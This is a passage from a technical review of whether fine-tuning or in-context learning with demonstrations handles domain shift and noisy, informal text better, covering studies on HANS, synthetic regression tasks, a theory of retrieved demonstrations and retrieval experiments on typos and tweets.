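The main source tasks were two natural language inference collections, RTE and MNLI, reduced to the question of whether the second sentence follows from the first. The target was HANS, a challenge set for catching models that rely on shared words. For example, "The singer thanked the drummer" and "The drummer thanked the singer" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. A second challenge set, PAWS, applies a similar test to paraphrases, with pairs such as "trains from Leeds to York" and "trains from York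 to Leeds".

This table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning was ahead of prompting on HANS. A negative number means that prompting was ahead.

| Fine-tuned model | Prompted model | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 2 | 1 |
| 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 3 | 1 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 12 | 9 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | 11 | 8 |
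| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 | 0 |
| 350 million | 30 billion | −9 | −7 |

The last row compares a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one, a mismatch that Mosbach and colleagues criticise. The prompted model wins by seven to nine points, but the advantage of prompting almost disappears when both models have 30 billion parameters, and fine-tuning is clearly ahead at 6.7 and 13 billion. A second family of models, Pythia, gave similar results on RTE, with fine-tuning level or ahead at every size up to 12 billion.

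Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also did better at 30 billion parameters. That conclusion depends on which version of the fine-tuned model one keeps. The score on HANS can swing widely during training, and the table uses the versions that did best in the source domain. Fine-tuning looks better if one keeps the versions that did best on HANS itself, but choosing those requires labelled examples from the target domain. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 50 such examples were enough to tell good versions from bad ones.

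The PAWS results show very little about how well either method transfers to a new domain, because most of the models hadn't learned the task in the source domain. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better on the source task than a program that always gives the most common answer, and most of the prompted models didn't beat it either.

### What the objection overturns

The OPT results undermine the claim that fine-tuning inherently makes a model worse in new domains, but they do not invalidate the scores that Calderon and colleagues measured. Someone choosing between a small classifier on their own computer and a large prompted model from a company needs to know which does better, whether or not size explains the difference. The large prompted model did better at sentiment analysis across domains, and the small fine-tuned one did better at question answering.

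The two studies also used very different amounts of training data. A model has far less opportunity to pick up the habits of one domain from 16 examples than from 10,000. Mosbach and colleagues tried up to 128 examples in their main set-up and found that the larger models then did better on HANS as well. But 128 is still a small number for fine-tuning.

OPT also performed poorly when prompted. The 30-billion-parameter version averaged 71.4% on MNLI with two possible answers, while GPT-4 reached an F1 of 87 on three domains of the same collection with all three possible answers. Results from a model that gains little from its demonstrations may not show how a better model would handle a change of domain.

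Size matters among prompted models too. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, gave four InstructGPT models 16 positive and 16 negative reviews from one dataset and tested them on 100 reviews from either the same dataset or another. They replaced the labels with the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so that the models had to learn the task from the demonstrations:

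| Demonstrations | Test reviews | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 80% | 91% | 94% | 93% |
| SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | 54% | 63% | 90% | 93% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | 44% | 61% | 90% | 92% |

The test reviews in the first and last rows come from the same dataset, so the difference between those rows is the target drop. It was 36 points for the smallest model, which fell to about the level of guessing, and one point for the largest.

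The result is striking because the domain changed so little. Both datasets consist of film reviews, and according to Yuan and colleagues the sentences in SST come from the Rotten Tomatoes website. With ordinary labels, the small models would probably have lost less, because they could have used what they already knew about the words "positive" and "negative". Still, a small prompted model can do worse when the domain changes, even though its weights stay fixed.

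### Newer comparisons on equal terms

More recent work has mostly supported the objection. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the methods on 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They argue that earlier studies disagree because some gave one method a larger model or more examples, and others, including the question-answering study, fine-tuned too briefly. That study went through the training data only two to five times.

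To avoid these problems, Ghosh and colleagues invented small artificial languages whose sentences are strings of tokens. In one language, for example, one building block can be either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and rules determine how blocks combine. The models couldn't have seen these languages before, and the researchers knew exactly which strings belonged to each one. They gave every model up to 1,024 strings, either in the prompt or as training data, and used the best number of repetitions for each method. They tested whether the model gave valid strings a higher probability than similar strings that broke the rules.

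In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison on artificial languages, fine-tuning generally did better on new strings from the same language. On strings from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only when the second language was close to the first. Ghosh and colleagues also repeated the comparison on MNLI, where fine-tuning handled the shift better, as Mosbach and colleagues had found. However, strings in artificial languages have no meaning, so the tests on them leave out much of what makes a new online community difficult, which is what its words mean.

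*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports a result that, unlike the others, favours in-context learning. Models received new information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and with the same data, the prompted models could often apply it more flexibly. The experiment used data constructed to keep the information separate from anything the models already knew. Applying new information is a different skill from labelling familiar kinds of text in a new domain, so the result doesn't contradict the others. It suggests that the better method depends on what the model has to transfer.

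The choice of target also makes a large difference. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT and the newer OLMo 2 for natural language inference and tested them on several collections. Their study, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, shares two authors with the OPT comparison. These are some of the accuracy scores after training on 128 examples from the SNLI collection. Guessing would give 50%.

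| Test collection | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

OPT generalised much better than OLMo 2 on SciTail but much worse on PAWS, so a study that used only one of these datasets could rank the models either way. OPT did well on MNLI but no better than guessing on PAWS.

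Boglioni and colleagues also followed the scores during training. A model that improves in its source domain tends to improve elsewhere too, so they first subtracted the part of each score predictable from the source score. They checked whether the remaining rises and falls on one collection matched those on another. Some matched and others went in opposite directions, and the same two collections could show either pattern depending on the model. Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

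All of these models were fine-tuned, so the study can't show whether prompted models are equally unpredictable. But it weakens any general claim about the two methods based on HANS alone. Calderon and colleagues' evidence is better in this respect because they tested many pairs of domains, even though their models differed in size.

### A new domain is not a test of spelling

None of the main experiments isolates irregular spelling. Kumar and Mishra's survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists noisy input and data from a new distribution as separate aspects of robustness. HANS contains no deliberate misspellings. The summarisation task uses informal text, but both the source and the target are Reddit posts, so the topic changes much more than the writing style.

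Moving from edited text to social media comes closer, as when T5-large fell from 90.9 on Amazon reviews to 49.9 on tweets. But the tweets also covered different topics and were much shorter, averaging about 20 words compared with 55. The same model did even worse, at 47.4, on DynaSent, a set of sentences chosen or written to be difficult for sentiment models. DynaSent is very close to Yelp reviews by the measure of similarity that Yuan and colleagues used, yet the model scored 89.3 on Yelp. A drop of more than 40 points can therefore occur without any move to social media, so we can't tell from the tweet result how much spelling contributed.

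Separating the effect of irregular spelling from that of a change of domain would take four tests of each model. The input would be posts from a new community, either as written or with standardised spelling. The examples would come from either that community or another domain, with their spelling matched to the input. If the target drop (the points lost by using examples from the other domain) were eight on the original posts and seven on the standardised ones, irregular spelling would have made the change of domain only slightly more damaging. If the drops were eight and two, spelling would be the main reason the examples failed to transfer.

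## Why can demonstrations from another domain mislead a model?

Demonstrations give a model clues about what the task is and which labels go with which texts. If they come from another domain, they can suggest the wrong task, or their labels can follow a rule that doesn't hold for the input. Researchers have studied this in small models trained on number problems, where they control everything the model has seen, and through a mathematical theory of retrieved demonstrations. Both approaches deal with much simpler learners than a large language model. They can explain why accuracy drops, but they can't predict by how much.

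### Fitting a line from examples in the prompt

Most of the small-model studies use a set-up from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). A very simple version of such a prompt would be:

> 2 → 6, 5 → 15, 4 → ?

The rule is to multiply by a hidden weight, here 3, so the answer is 12. The weight changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorise it and has to work it out from the examples. In the experiments, each input is a list of perhaps 10 or 20 numbers, each with its own hidden weight, and the label is the sum of the products. Researchers train a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) from scratch on many such prompts, then freeze the network's own weights and test it on new rules. On prompts like those in training, it predicts about as well as least squares, the standard line-fitting method, which picks the weights that give the smallest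 total squared error on the examples.

In a test, the whole prompt can differ from the prompts in training, or the demonstrations can differ from the final input, called the query. For a language model, the first kind of difference would mean text unlike most of what it was trained on, such as posts full of unfamiliar slang. Putting book reviews above an airline complaint is an example of only the second kind.

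### When the inputs change

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, changed the inputs throughout the prompt but kept the rules the same. In training, each of the ten numbers in an input averaged 0, and about 95% of them fell between −2 and 2. A mild shift raised the average to 2, and a severe shift raised it to 4, which fewer than one in 30,000 of the training numbers exceeded.

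Under the mild shift, the transformer's predictions got worse gradually, while those of a simpler network became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither network could learn from the prompt. Least squares would still have worked, because ten error-free examples are enough to calculate ten weights exactly, regardless of the inputs' average. The transformer had therefore learned a method that matched least squares only on familiar inputs. A network's ranking on familiar prompts also didn't predict its ranking on shifted ones.

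Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, worked out mathematically what goes wrong in a transformer with a single, simplified attention layer. With one number per input and long prompts, its prediction is approximately:

prediction = query × (average of input × label in the prompt) / (average squared input in training)

Suppose the hidden weight is 3, so every label is three times its input. The average of input × label in the prompt is then three times the average squared input. The transformer divides this average by a constant it learned in training, which is about the average squared input in the training data, and multiplies the result by the query. If the prompt's inputs are about as large as those in training, the prediction is 3 × query, which is correct. If they are twice as large, their squares are four times as large, and the prediction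 becomes 12 × query, even though every label in the demonstrations is correct. Least squares avoids this error because it divides by the average squared input in the prompt itself.

The same formula shows which other changes do no harm. If only the query is unusual and there are plenty of demonstrations, the averages still cancel and the prediction is right. With few demonstrations, the query may depend on something that none of them cover. For instance, if one of the input numbers is zero in every demonstration and is the only non-zero number in the query, the prediction can be zero whatever the correct answer is. Changing the rule is also fairly safe. If the labels are noisy or follow a curve, the model comes close to the best straight line through the examples, though it can't fit the curve.

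Varied training only partly solved the problem with unusual inputs. When Zhang and colleagues varied the spread of the inputs from prompt to prompt in training, the simplified transformer still failed. In one such case, its predictions averaged a third of the correct value, because a single stored constant can't suit every prompt. They also trained larger models with GPT-2's architecture. These handled moderate changes, but those trained with a fixed spread failed on inputs two or three times as large. Varied training helped, but the models were still less accurate than least squares on the largest inputs. Their errors also jumped when a prompt contained more demonstrations than any training prompt.

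### When the task is unfamiliar

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied the rules instead of the inputs. A rule's ten hidden weights define an arrow in ten-dimensional space, and similar rules have arrows that point in similar directions. The researchers trained each model only on rules whose arrows were within a certain angle of one fixed arrow, then tested it on rules with arrows in every direction.

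Models trained on angles up to a little under 120° did well only on the kind of rule they had seen. Models trained on angles up to more than roughly 120° did about equally well on all rules, including those pointing almost the opposite way. With noisy labels, or when the model had to choose between two classes, the change came at around 135°. The number of layers made no difference.

An angle of 120° covers about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions. With three weights per rule, where the change also came near 120°, it covers 75%. These models therefore generalised to missing tasks only after training on most of the possible ones.

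On familiar tasks, models trained on a narrow range of rules (up to about 90°) beat least squares when the prompt contained only a few examples, because they had learned which weights were likely. What they had learned made their predictions wrong on unfamiliar rules.

Some researchers conclude that in-context learning consists mainly of recognising a known task. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, analysed models trained on a mixture of hidden tasks. They proved, under mild assumptions, that such a model can pick up one of these tasks efficiently from a prompt, and described this as identifying the task more than learning it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained a GPT-2 model on mathematical functions and tested it on functions of other kinds. The model performed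 poorly, and appeared to fit the examples with a function of a kind it had learned in training.

Goddard and colleagues, however, calculated how well an ideal learner would do if it considered only rules from the training range. On rules outside that range, it could at best pick the closest one it knew, and the transformers did better. They therefore can't simply have been choosing from a list of rules they had seen. Learning the general form of the rule, such as a weighted sum, and not just particular sets of weights would explain the findings.

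If language models work in a similar way, demonstrations could mislead them even when every label is correct. Suppose the demonstrations come from a restaurant forum: "the oysters made me sick" (negative) and "sick for two days after eating here" (negative). The input is "new songs r sick". The demonstrations fit the intended task of judging sentiment, but they also fit the task of detecting reports of illness. A model that infers the second task will probably answer "negative".

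### How far this applies to language models

A language model is trained on a far greater variety of tasks than a small transformer trained only on weighted sums. By analogy with the study of angles, this variety should make it less specialised, which would fit the small drops in performance of large prompted models in the tests of domain shift described earlier. But nobody has a measure of angle for language tasks, so the study's thresholds can't be applied to them.

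Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found signs of both learning and recognition in large language models. The models' predictions almost always depended on the labels in the prompt, and they could learn tasks that were new to them. But they had difficulty fully overcoming preferences from their original training, and they didn't weight all the information in the prompt equally. A model that strongly associates "sick" with illness may therefore need more than a couple of demonstrations to change its answer.

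*Illusion or Algorithm?* (2025) reports that language models could continue patterns of randomly ordered tokens, which they are unlikely to have memorised, but did worse when the tokens were rare. Slang and misspellings often produce unusual tokens, so a pattern may be harder to pick up from informal demonstrations than from standard ones. The experiment used artificial patterns and didn't test this.

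The two kinds of model also may not learn from a prompt in the same way. One popular theory, based largely on the regression experiments, is that a transformer reading demonstrations in effect carries out gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used in ordinary training. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Position*, found that demonstrations and gradient descent changed language models' outputs differently, and regard the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

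### Nine tasks with nothing to look up

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, used real language models but gave them artificial tasks, so that they had to rely on the prompt instead of what they already knew about words. Four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) each made 1.89 million predictions on nine tasks. One was to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of zeros. Others involved checking a route through a maze, finding a pattern in a string, and working out the balance of a vending machine.

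Average accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and peaked at 50 to 100, far more than most few-shot prompts contain. With many demonstrations, their order and the proportion of each label made little difference. But accuracy fell as the test inputs became less like the demonstrations, especially when the prompt told the model to reason step by step or when the model had optimised its own instructions.

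de Wynter concludes that the models relied on statistical regularities in the prompt more than on the relationships that define the task. The task of counting zeros shows how that could happen. Take these four invented demonstrations:

| String | Even number of zeros? |
|---|---|
| 1001 | yes |
| 0111 | no |
| 1100 | yes |
| 1110 | no |

The rule "answer no if there are more ones than zeros" fits all four demonstrations, but it gives the wrong answer for 11111100, which has two zeros. Longer strings with more ones expose the shortcut, while similar short strings might not.

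Other results also suggest that the models hadn't fully learned the tasks. Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by up to 31%, and simple methods such as decision trees beat the models' average on about half of the tasks. With enough demonstrations, the models did nearly as well when random words replaced those in the instructions. If this also applies to ordinary labelling, many demonstrations from the wrong domain could outweigh an instruction that describes the right one.

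The study's standard for learning is stricter than the usual mathematical definition, which requires success only on inputs distributed like the examples. The study also requires accuracy to hold up on inputs distributed differently. It tested four models from 2023 and 2024, none of them reasoning models. Its tasks were designed to stop models from using their knowledge of language, which they can use when labelling ordinary posts.

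### A theory of retrieved demonstrations

Zhu and colleagues developed a theory that covers both covariate shift and posterior drift. Earlier theories of retrieval had assumed that the best prediction for a given input is the same in both domains. The new theory concerns tasks with two labels, such as positive and negative, and uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *P* | The source: the texts and labels from which the searchable collection is drawn |
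| *Q* | The target: the texts to be labelled and their correct labels |
| η*P*(*x*), η*Q*(*x*) | The probability that text *x* is positive in the source, and in the target |
| κ | The lowest relative signal strength at which source labels count as reliable |
| ε | The largest share of target texts that may fall below κ |
| λ | The overlap limit: a target text may be at most λ times as common in one domain as in the other |

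Relative signal strength measures how clearly the source points to the label that is more likely in the target:

relative signal strength = (η*P*(*x*) − 0.5) / (η*Q*(*x*) − 0.5)

Suppose "this is sick" is positive 90% of the time in a music forum, the target domain, and 70% of the time in the source domain. These rates are 0.4 and 0.2 above an even split, so the relative signal strength is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. The right label is still the more common one in the source, but by a smaller margin. If the phrase is positive only 30% of the time in the source, the more common label there is the opposite of the target's. The ratio is then negative, which counts as a strength of zero.

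The theory also has to allow for unavoidable errors. Even someone who knows the forum perfectly will be wrong about "this is sick" 10% of the time. A classifier's excess risk is its error rate minus the lowest error rate that anyone could achieve. For any classifier, Zhu and colleagues prove that:

target excess risk ≤ ε + (λ/κ) × source excess risk

With ε = 0.05, λ = 2, κ = 0.5 and a source excess risk of 0.02, the excess risk in the target domain is at most 0.05 + (2/0.5) × 0.02 = 0.13. If the best possible classifier misclassifies 10% of target examples, this one misclassifies at most 23%.

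The proof splits the target texts into two groups. For the unreliable 5%, it assumes that the classifier gets every one wrong with the maximum excess risk of 1, which adds 0.05. For the rest, the source and target favour the same label, so a bad choice in one domain is also bad in the other, but it can add more error in the target. In the forum, calling "this is sick" negative is wrong 90% of the time, while calling it positive is wrong 10% of the time, so the bad choice raises the error rate by 80 points. In the source, where 70% of uses are positive, it raises the error rate by only 40 points. This difference is the factor 1/κ, here 2. Such texts can also be up to twice as common in the target, which is the factor λ. The source excess risk of 0.02 can therefore become at most 0.08.

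### The error that more examples can't remove

The bound is a worst case, and the real error may be much lower. But Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from the source collection can guarantee a target excess risk below ε/2.

Suppose 5% of the target posts say "this is sick", and the source labels this text positive exactly half of the time. The phrase could always be praise in one target community and always a complaint in another. The source data is the same in both cases, so a method can't use it to tell which community the posts come from. A method that always gives the same answer will be wrong about all of these posts in one community, and a method that guesses at random will be wrong about half of them in each. Either way, its excess risk is at least 2.5% in at least one community, no matter how many source examples it has.

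A language model can do better in a particular community if it has already learned how people there talk, or if the instruction describes it. The result rules out only a method that does better in every possible community.

Labelled examples from the target don't have this problem, but a model learns more slowly from them if they are chosen at random. Of 16 random posts from the music forum, perhaps only a few will resemble the input, while a search through a large source collection can find 16 examples that all do. The theory models the learner as a vote among the nearest examples, so the learner uses all of the retrieved demonstrations but only the closest of the random ones.

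How much faster a model learns from retrieved demonstrations than from random ones depends on how similar the labels of neighbouring texts are and on how many texts have two almost equally likely labels. In one fairly well-behaved case (where the paper's parameters α and β both equal 1), using eight times as many demonstrations divides the bound for random target demonstrations by four. For retrieved demonstrations, it divides the part of the bound above ε by eight. Domain shift makes that part larger, by a factor of 16 when λ = 2 and κ = 0.5.

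The collection also has to be large enough for the search to find close matches. In a simulation with 64 retrieved demonstrations, the excess error of a nearest-neighbour vote was 0.109 with a collection of 256 examples, 0.019 with 512 and 0.009 with 1,024. Larger collections hardly reduced the error further.

### Where retrieval stopped helping

To test the effect of drift, Zhu and colleagues created artificial data and reversed the source's label probabilities for a share ε of the inputs. They tried the nearest-neighbour vote and TabPFN, a model trained to label rows of a table from examples. With 16 demonstrations, the nearest-neighbour vote did better with retrieved source examples than with random target examples until ε reached about 0.4, and TabPFN did so until about 0.5. With 512 demonstrations, random target examples became the better choice once ε reached about 0.08. That many target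 examples were enough to learn the task well, so the benefit of retrieval no longer made up for the errors from drift.

They then tested language models on Sentiment140, a collection of tweets that other researchers had asked people to rate again on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Four or five people rated each tweet, and they disagreed about 40% of the time. The task was to predict how a particular person would rate a tweet, which made each of 878 people a separate target. The source was one of four collections, and the comparison was with random examples of the person's own ratings. These are the error rates of Qwen3.5-4B:

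| Demonstrations | Random, own ratings | Retrieved, own ratings | Retrieved, own and 100 other people's | Retrieved, all 1,481 people's | Retrieved, other people's only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.8% | 26.3% | 26.5% | 53.5% | 63.3% |
| 8 | 48.1% | 16.9% | 22.5% | 50.4% | 62.8% |
| 16 | 34.8% | 9.8% | 16.2% | 49.1% | 61.5% |
| 32 | 11.7% | 7.2% | 14.2% | 48.0% | 61.9% |

Retrieving demonstrations from a person's own ratings always worked best. Adding ratings from 100 other people did limited harm, and retrieval still beat random selection with up to 16 demonstrations. When the collection included everyone's ratings, retrieval did no better than random selection when each used four demonstrations, and far worse when each used 32. Zhu and colleagues conclude that pooling all available data is not a safe default, and that a smaller collection that matches the target can be better.

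A larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, made better use of well-matched examples. Its error was 11.8% with four examples retrieved from the person's own ratings, but 52.2% with four from everyone's ratings, almost the same as the smaller model's. The prompt didn't show who had given each rating, so even a very capable model couldn't tell which examples were the person's own.

Some of these error rates are suspiciously low. With 32 random examples, the model predicted 88% of the ratings exactly, on a scale where people often disagree. A likely explanation is that each person's labelled examples (at most 40) included the test tweet or a near copy. If so, a random choice of 4, 8, 16 or 32 out of 40 would include it 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of the time. Suppose the model is always right when the chosen examples include the copy and wrong 60% of the time when they don't. Its error rates would then be 54%, 48%,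 36% and 12%, which are very close to those in the table. The assumed 60% is also close to the error rate when the collection left out the person's own ratings.

If this explanation is right, the experiment still shows posterior drift in a very pure form, because the same tweet appears with different people's labels and the model cannot determine whose rating to follow. But the experiment greatly exaggerates how much retrieval would help with posts the person has never rated.

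### Applying the theory to informal text

The guarantee holds only if every kind of text in the target also occurs in the source. Suppose the source contains only newspaper reviews and the input is the post "she was sooooo gd". If none of the reviews resembles the post, no value of λ satisfies the overlap condition, so the bound doesn't apply. The model may still label the post correctly because of what it learned in its original training, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

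Weak overlap can also make the guarantee useless. If heavily abbreviated posts make up 10% of the target and 0.1% of the source, λ must be at least 100. With the other values from the worked example, the limit becomes 0.05 + (100/0.5) × 0.02 = 4.05, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1.

Whether a search treats two texts as similar depends partly on its embeddings. If the embeddings place "sooooo gd" next to "so good", standard reviews can provide useful neighbours for informal posts. Normalising the spelling could have the same effect. Neither would deal with posterior drift, since "sick" is spelled the same in a music forum and a restaurant forum but can mean different things.

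The theory has other limits. Its proofs cover only two labels, so the experiment with five-point ratings can support its general predictions but not its exact bounds. The learning rates also assume that the model only takes a vote among nearby examples. TabPFN behaved much like such a vote on the artificial data, but a language model also uses the instruction and its knowledge of the words. ε and κ depend on how the target community labels its posts, so estimating them requires labelled posts from that community, which could also serve as demonstrations.

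## Do retrieved demonstrations make up for the loss?

Retrieving demonstrations that resemble the input usually improves accuracy when the collection contains labelled text from the input's domain. The evidence is weaker for misspelled inputs and for collections from another domain. In two studies from 2023, ChatGPT usually did better with random demonstrations than with similar ones. Similar demonstrations recovered some of the accuracy ChatGPT lost to typos, but random ones usually recovered more.

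### Three ways to search for examples

A retriever gives every labelled example a score for the current input and copies the highest-scoring ones into the prompt. The oldest common scoring method, BM25, adds up the words that an example shares with the input and gives rare words more weight. With typical settings, the score is a sum over the input's words:

score = sum of weight × 2.5*f* / (*f* + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75*L*))

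Here *f* is how often the word occurs in the example, and *L* is the example's length divided by the average length. In one common version, the weight of a word that occurs in *n* of *N* examples is ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5)/(*n* + 0.5)). Suppose that in a collection of 10,000 posts, 10 contain "encore" and 4,000 contain "was". A post of average length that shares "encore" with the input gains 6.9 points, while one that shares "was" gains 0.9. A second "encore" in the same post raises the word's contribution by only 43%.

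Embedding search can match "the gig was brilliant" to "great concert" even though they share no words. It needs more memory and computation than BM25.

The third method trains a retriever on which examples helped. In *Dr.ICL*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) illustrate why this might be useful with a puzzle about chickens and rabbits that have 35 heads and 94 legs between them. An ordinary search may return facts about animals, but a model would learn more from another problem with two unknowns. For each question in the training data, they found 100 candidate examples by embedding search. They put each candidate in front of the question and recorded the probability a language model assigned to the correct answer. The five candidates that produced the highest probabilities became positive examples for training the retriever, and the least helpful ones became negative examples.

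Luo and colleagues tested all three methods on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. On average across five question-answering and reasoning datasets, BM25 and embedding search both found better demonstrations than random selection. With one demonstration in the prompt, average accuracy on three of these datasets was 49.8% with embedding search and 51.1% with the trained retriever. With several demonstrations, the trained retriever's advantage shrank to 0.2 points. Retrieval also helped a version of PaLM that had already been trained on the same examples, so labelled data can still be useful for prompting after fine-tuning.

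On one dataset, part of the benefit came from retrieving examples that contained the answer. When embedding search retrieved a single example, its answer matched the question's about 12% of the time. Luo and colleagues read 100 of these matching examples and found that most paraphrased the question. On the other datasets, retrieved examples shared the correct answer about as often as chance would predict, so the model must have benefited from them in another way.

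These gains, like GPT-4o's gain from retrieved tweets on WNUT 2017, all come from collections in the same domain as the input. Someone starting work on a new community's text may have only unlabelled posts from that community, or only labelled text from elsewhere.

### Requests with typos

The most detailed test of retrieval on noisy text concerns slot filling, the task of finding the details of a request. In "find me a cheap hotel in the north", "cheap" is the price and "north" is the area. In *Revisit Input Perturbation Problems for LLMs*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on 30 clean requests and 30 requests for each of five kinds of alteration. One kind, which they call typos, consists mainly of non-standard abbreviations.

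Without demonstrations, ChatGPT's F1 was 71.43 on clean requests and 40.65 on those with typos. The F1 of PSSAT, a small fine-tuned model designed to handle such noise, fell from 96.42 to 68.34. This drop was almost as large as ChatGPT's, but PSSAT still scored 28 points higher on the requests with typos.

Dong and colleagues then added demonstrations to ChatGPT's prompt, either whole labelled requests or single phrases with their labels ("north is area"). They drew them from the clean training data or from a version that a program had damaged, and chose them at random or by embedding search:

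| Demonstrations | Collection | Clean input, random | Clean input, retrieved | Typos, random | Typos, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.4 | 71.4 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Whole requests | Clean | 76.9 | 56.5 | 58.7 | 54.8 |
| Whole requests | Damaged | 68.2 | 61.4 | 65.0 | 51.7 |
| Single phrases | Clean | 74.1 | 53.7 | 62.2 | 52.9 |
| Single phrases | Damaged | 78.4 | 70.5 | 58.5 | 51.7 |

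Every kind of demonstration helped with typos, but random selection did better than retrieval in each row. Dong and colleagues also tested a mixed collection and four other kinds of altered request. Random selection did better in 29 of the 36 comparisons overall.

The best score on typos, 65.0, is only about three points below PSSAT's. However, it is the best of twelve set-ups, picked after seeing the test results, and PSSAT was far ahead on clean requests. When the demonstrations were whole requests retrieved from the clean collection, typos lowered ChatGPT's score by less than two points, but mainly because these demonstrations had already lowered its score on clean requests by 15 points.

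Dong and colleagues suggest that retrieval failed because noisy requests had no close matches in the collection, with similarity scores generally below 0.4, while random selection at least provided variety. But retrieval did worst when both the requests and the collection were clean, scoring 20 points below random selection for both kinds of demonstration. That result is hard to explain if low similarity caused by noise was the main problem.

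A more likely explanation is that the retrieved examples were too similar. Ten requests for cheap hotels show a model how to label prices but not departure times. This would also explain why results with retrieved demonstrations kept improving as Dong and colleagues added more, while results with randomly selected ones levelled off. They did not report how many kinds of detail each prompt covered, so this explanation is untested.

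The table also compares clean with damaged demonstrations. When the demonstrations were whole requests chosen at random, ChatGPT did better with ones that matched the input. It scored 6 points higher with damaged demonstrations on requests with typos, and 9 points higher with clean ones on clean requests. When the demonstrations were single phrases, it did better with ones that didn't match. Dong and colleagues argue that damaged phrases can teach a model the wrong boundaries, but this doesn't explain why they worked better on clean requests.

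Chance may explain some of these contradictions. Each request makes up about 3% of a test set of 30, and the researchers entered the prompts by hand on ChatGPT's website, where the same prompt can produce different answers. Chance is less likely to explain the 20-point gaps than the smaller ones.

Demonstrations helped less when several kinds of noise occurred together. On a second dataset, ChatGPT scored 59.7 on clean requests and 26.1 on requests with three kinds of noise at once. Whole-request demonstrations raised the noisy score to 30.7 and the clean score to 67.2, so the gap grew.

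### A few dozen examples from COVID-19 tweets

A search for demonstrations can't do much with a tiny collection of labelled examples. *Named Entity Recognition in COVID-19 tweets with Entity Knowledge Augmentation* (Zhang and Liu, 2025) covers the task of finding seven types of name in tweets, including drugs, vaccines and symptoms. In the "5-shot" setting, the labelled data contained at least five names of each type, or a few dozen in all.

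The study covers two prompting methods that retrieve similar examples. GPT-NER has the model copy the sentence with markers around the names and then check its own answers. RT ("retrieving and thinking") has the model identify the names step by step. The fine-tuned models were versions of BERT trained on text from the same field, COVID-Twitter-BERT for the tweets and PubMedBERT for a second test on abstracts of medical papers:

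| Method | Tweets, 5-shot | Tweets, 10-shot | Abstracts, 5-shot | Abstracts, 10-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NER | 24.0 | 35.9 | 30.8 | 35.7 |
| RT | 34.6 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 39.6 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 16.8 | 27.2 | 35.9 | 51.8 |
| Fine-tuned BERT with generated examples | 43.7 | 50.5 | 64.3 | 69.1 |

On tweets, both prompting methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on the same few examples, though the fine-tuned model's 10-shot score varied by about 14 points between runs. COVID-Twitter-BERT reached 83.9 with the full training data, so retrieval did not make up for the lack of thousands of labelled tweets.

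GPT-NER and RT also did badly on the carefully edited abstracts, so informal writing can't be the whole reason for their low scores. The two datasets have different types of names, so the results don't show how much the style of the tweets mattered. They also don't show whether retrieval helped, because Zhang and Liu did not test either method with random demonstrations.

In the last row of the table, GPT-3.5 generated extra training data for BERT. It invented new names of each type and wrote tweets or abstracts containing them, and BERT learned from these along with the original examples. This worked much better than prompting for the labels directly. But the invented text added little when BERT already had the full training data, with the tweets raising the score only from 83.9 to 84.3.

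### Misspelled demonstrations

If the collection consists of informal posts, the demonstrations will contain misspellings too. Experiments on translation suggest that this does little harm as long as the answers are good. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* (2023) damaged either the original sentences in the demonstrations or their translations. In every model tested, changing the word order of the original sentences had little effect, while damaging the translations made the output much worse.

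Misspelled demonstrations may even be useful. Nishimwe and colleagues, whose comparison of translation rules appeared earlier, cite a 2024 study by Pan and others in which language models became more robust in translation after seeing examples with artificial or natural informal features. In the MulTypo experiments, by contrast, adding demonstrations barely changed the gap between clean and misspelled inputs. Models may learn something from demonstrations with the same kinds of noise as the input that they don't learn from ordinary ones. The slot-filling results with whole requests are also weak evidence for this.

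Most research on "noisy demonstrations" concerns a different problem, examples with wrong answers. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* that such examples considerably reduce the quality of generated text, although earlier work had reported that they do little harm to classification.

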